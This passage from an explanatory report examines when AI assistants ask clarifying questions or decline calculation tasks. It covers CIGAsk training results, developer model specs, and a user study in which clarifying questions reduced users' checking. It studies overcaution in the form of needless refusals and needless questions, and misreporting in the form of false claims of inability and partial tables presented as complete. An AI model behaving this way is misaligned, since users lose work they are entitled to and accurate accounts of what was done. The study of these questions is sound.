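If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The training multiplies this by 0.3, so the question earns 0.33 points. A question about information the model already has produces a gain of about zero, and on a clear request it also loses 0.3 points. The gain works much like the increase in p in the decision rule, and the loss works much like q.

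| Model and method | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt to ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Gemma-2-9B, CIGAsk | 81.3% | 3.1% | 0.774 |
| Zephyr-7B, CIGAsk | 71.2% | 4.4% | 0.709 |

With only a prompt, Qwen asked clarifying questions more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. CIGAsk training reversed this, but Qwen still asked about roughly a quarter of the clear requests. If 16% of the test requests were ambiguous, roughly 61% of the trained model's questions would have been needless, because clear requests were much more common. For Gemma, the figure would be about 17%.

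Gemma's answer score was almost as high as Qwen's, so a model can ask few needless questions and still ask most of the needed ones. However, Li and colleagues ran each version only once and don't explain the gap between the two models.

The timing reward had the larger effect on how often Qwen asked clarifying questions. Without it, the model asked on only 17.1% of ambiguous requests and 3.6% of clear ones. Without the information reward, it still asked on 76.3% of ambiguous requests and 16.7% of clear ones, but its answers after asking were worse. In one example, an untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", and the user repeated the request. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

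The training relies on labels marking which requests are ambiguous and on a simulated user who answers accurately. When a weaker model played the user, the trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. The researchers have not tested the method with real users or on much larger models.

### Calculation tools

A calculator raises p for any sum that the model can set up but not compute reliably. If it raises p from 0.7 to 0.99, an attempt is worthwhile even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 4, because the threshold is then 0.8. A calculator also gives the model less reason to say that it cannot do precise arithmetic. If the assistant in the old programming chats had been able to run code, it could have given a number as well as a program.

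A calculator cannot supply a missing interest rate, and it will compute a balance from an invented one. In Yang and Wang's engineering tests, a Python tool did not detectably change how often two models rejected impossible requests. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of needless refusals with and without a tool.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how their models should behave. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, included a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to a list in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October 2025 *Model Spec* advised agents to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions as appropriate.

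OpenAI has since added more about honesty to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a new section from August 2026, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and clearer guidance on false premises. In October 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of these are honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, and care, which includes doing work that people can rely on (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

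*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the new guidance for ambiguous requests as covering all the possibilities if the model can, and asking for clarification as needed. On the savings question without a rate, the model could give the balance at several common rates and ask which one applies.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude either to help as well as it can with all or part of a task, or to make clear where it is falling short. Claude need not give its reasons for declining, but it should be open about not helping.

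These rules cover some kinds of avoidance more clearly than others. A false claim of inability conflicts with OpenAI's rule on honesty, and presenting 60 rows of a repayment table as the complete schedule would break both companies' rules. A needless question less clearly breaks them, because phrases such as "as needed" don't specify how useful a question has to be. Openly refusing to produce the table would satisfy Anthropic's passage on openness, but the user would still not have the table.

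Written rules also describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Questions can make people check less

The decision rule includes the time a question takes but not its effect on what the user does next. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect with 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got recommendations straight away.

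Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. In the smart-lock task, for example, the user needed the lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves and respected the answer, but in the faulty version it recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
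| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, but they accepted more faulty recommendations. They did so more often when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned another topic (43%).

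We can add this to the decision rule. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 4 if the user accepts it and nothing if the user catches it. At the acceptance rates in the table, C would be 0.39 × 4 = 1.56 without questions and 0.52 × 4 = 2.08 with them. For p = 0.7 and V = 1:

- No question: 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.56 = 0.23
- Needless question: 0.7 − 0.3 × 2.08 = 0.08, minus q
- Useful question that raises p to 0.95: 0.95 − 0.05 × 2.08 = 0.85, minus q

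On these figures, a needless question would leave the user about 0.16 worse off, not counting the time it takes, but a useful question would still be well worth asking.

The numbers are only an illustration, because the study did not involve calculations and the participants rated the questions as useful. Needless questions might instead make people suspicious and lead them to check more. The recommendations also reflected people's answers, so Zheng and colleagues could not separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal reply.

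### How to test a remedy

A good test uses pairs of problems that differ by a single fact, such as the savings question with and without its interest rate. Researchers should report how often the model declines or questions the solvable problems and how often it answers the unsolvable ones. These invented results show why both are necessary:

| Remedy | Declined solvable problems | Answered unsolvable problems |
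|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% |
| "Always give an answer" | 2% | 85% |
| "Decline if you have any doubt" | 45% | 10% |
| A real improvement | 8% | 30% |

In the second and third rows, one error falls and the other rises. But in the last row both errors fall, so the model has become better at telling the two kinds of problem apart.

A single accuracy score can hide such an exchange, because it depends on the mix of problems. About 54% of the problems in Li and Gu's test were unanswerable, probably far more than in ordinary use. The table recalculates Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy for a mix in which only 5% are unanswerable:

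| Remedy | Accuracy with 54% unanswerable | Accuracy with 5% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 88.4% |
| Instruction | 81.9% | 89.5% |
| Training on one problem | 86.6% | 87.0% |

Training on one problem gives the best result on the original test but the worst on the second mix, where its needless refusals and other errors on solvable problems outweigh its benefits.

The test also has to include tasks that the model avoids. Chatbots declined only about 0.3% of the everyday calculations in the ORCA test, so 340 solvable problems would produce about one refusal. The solvable turbine disk problems that GPT-6-Luna often declined would be a better starting point. Researchers could apply a remedy, give the model the same problems again along with impossible versions, and check whether its extra attempts were correct.
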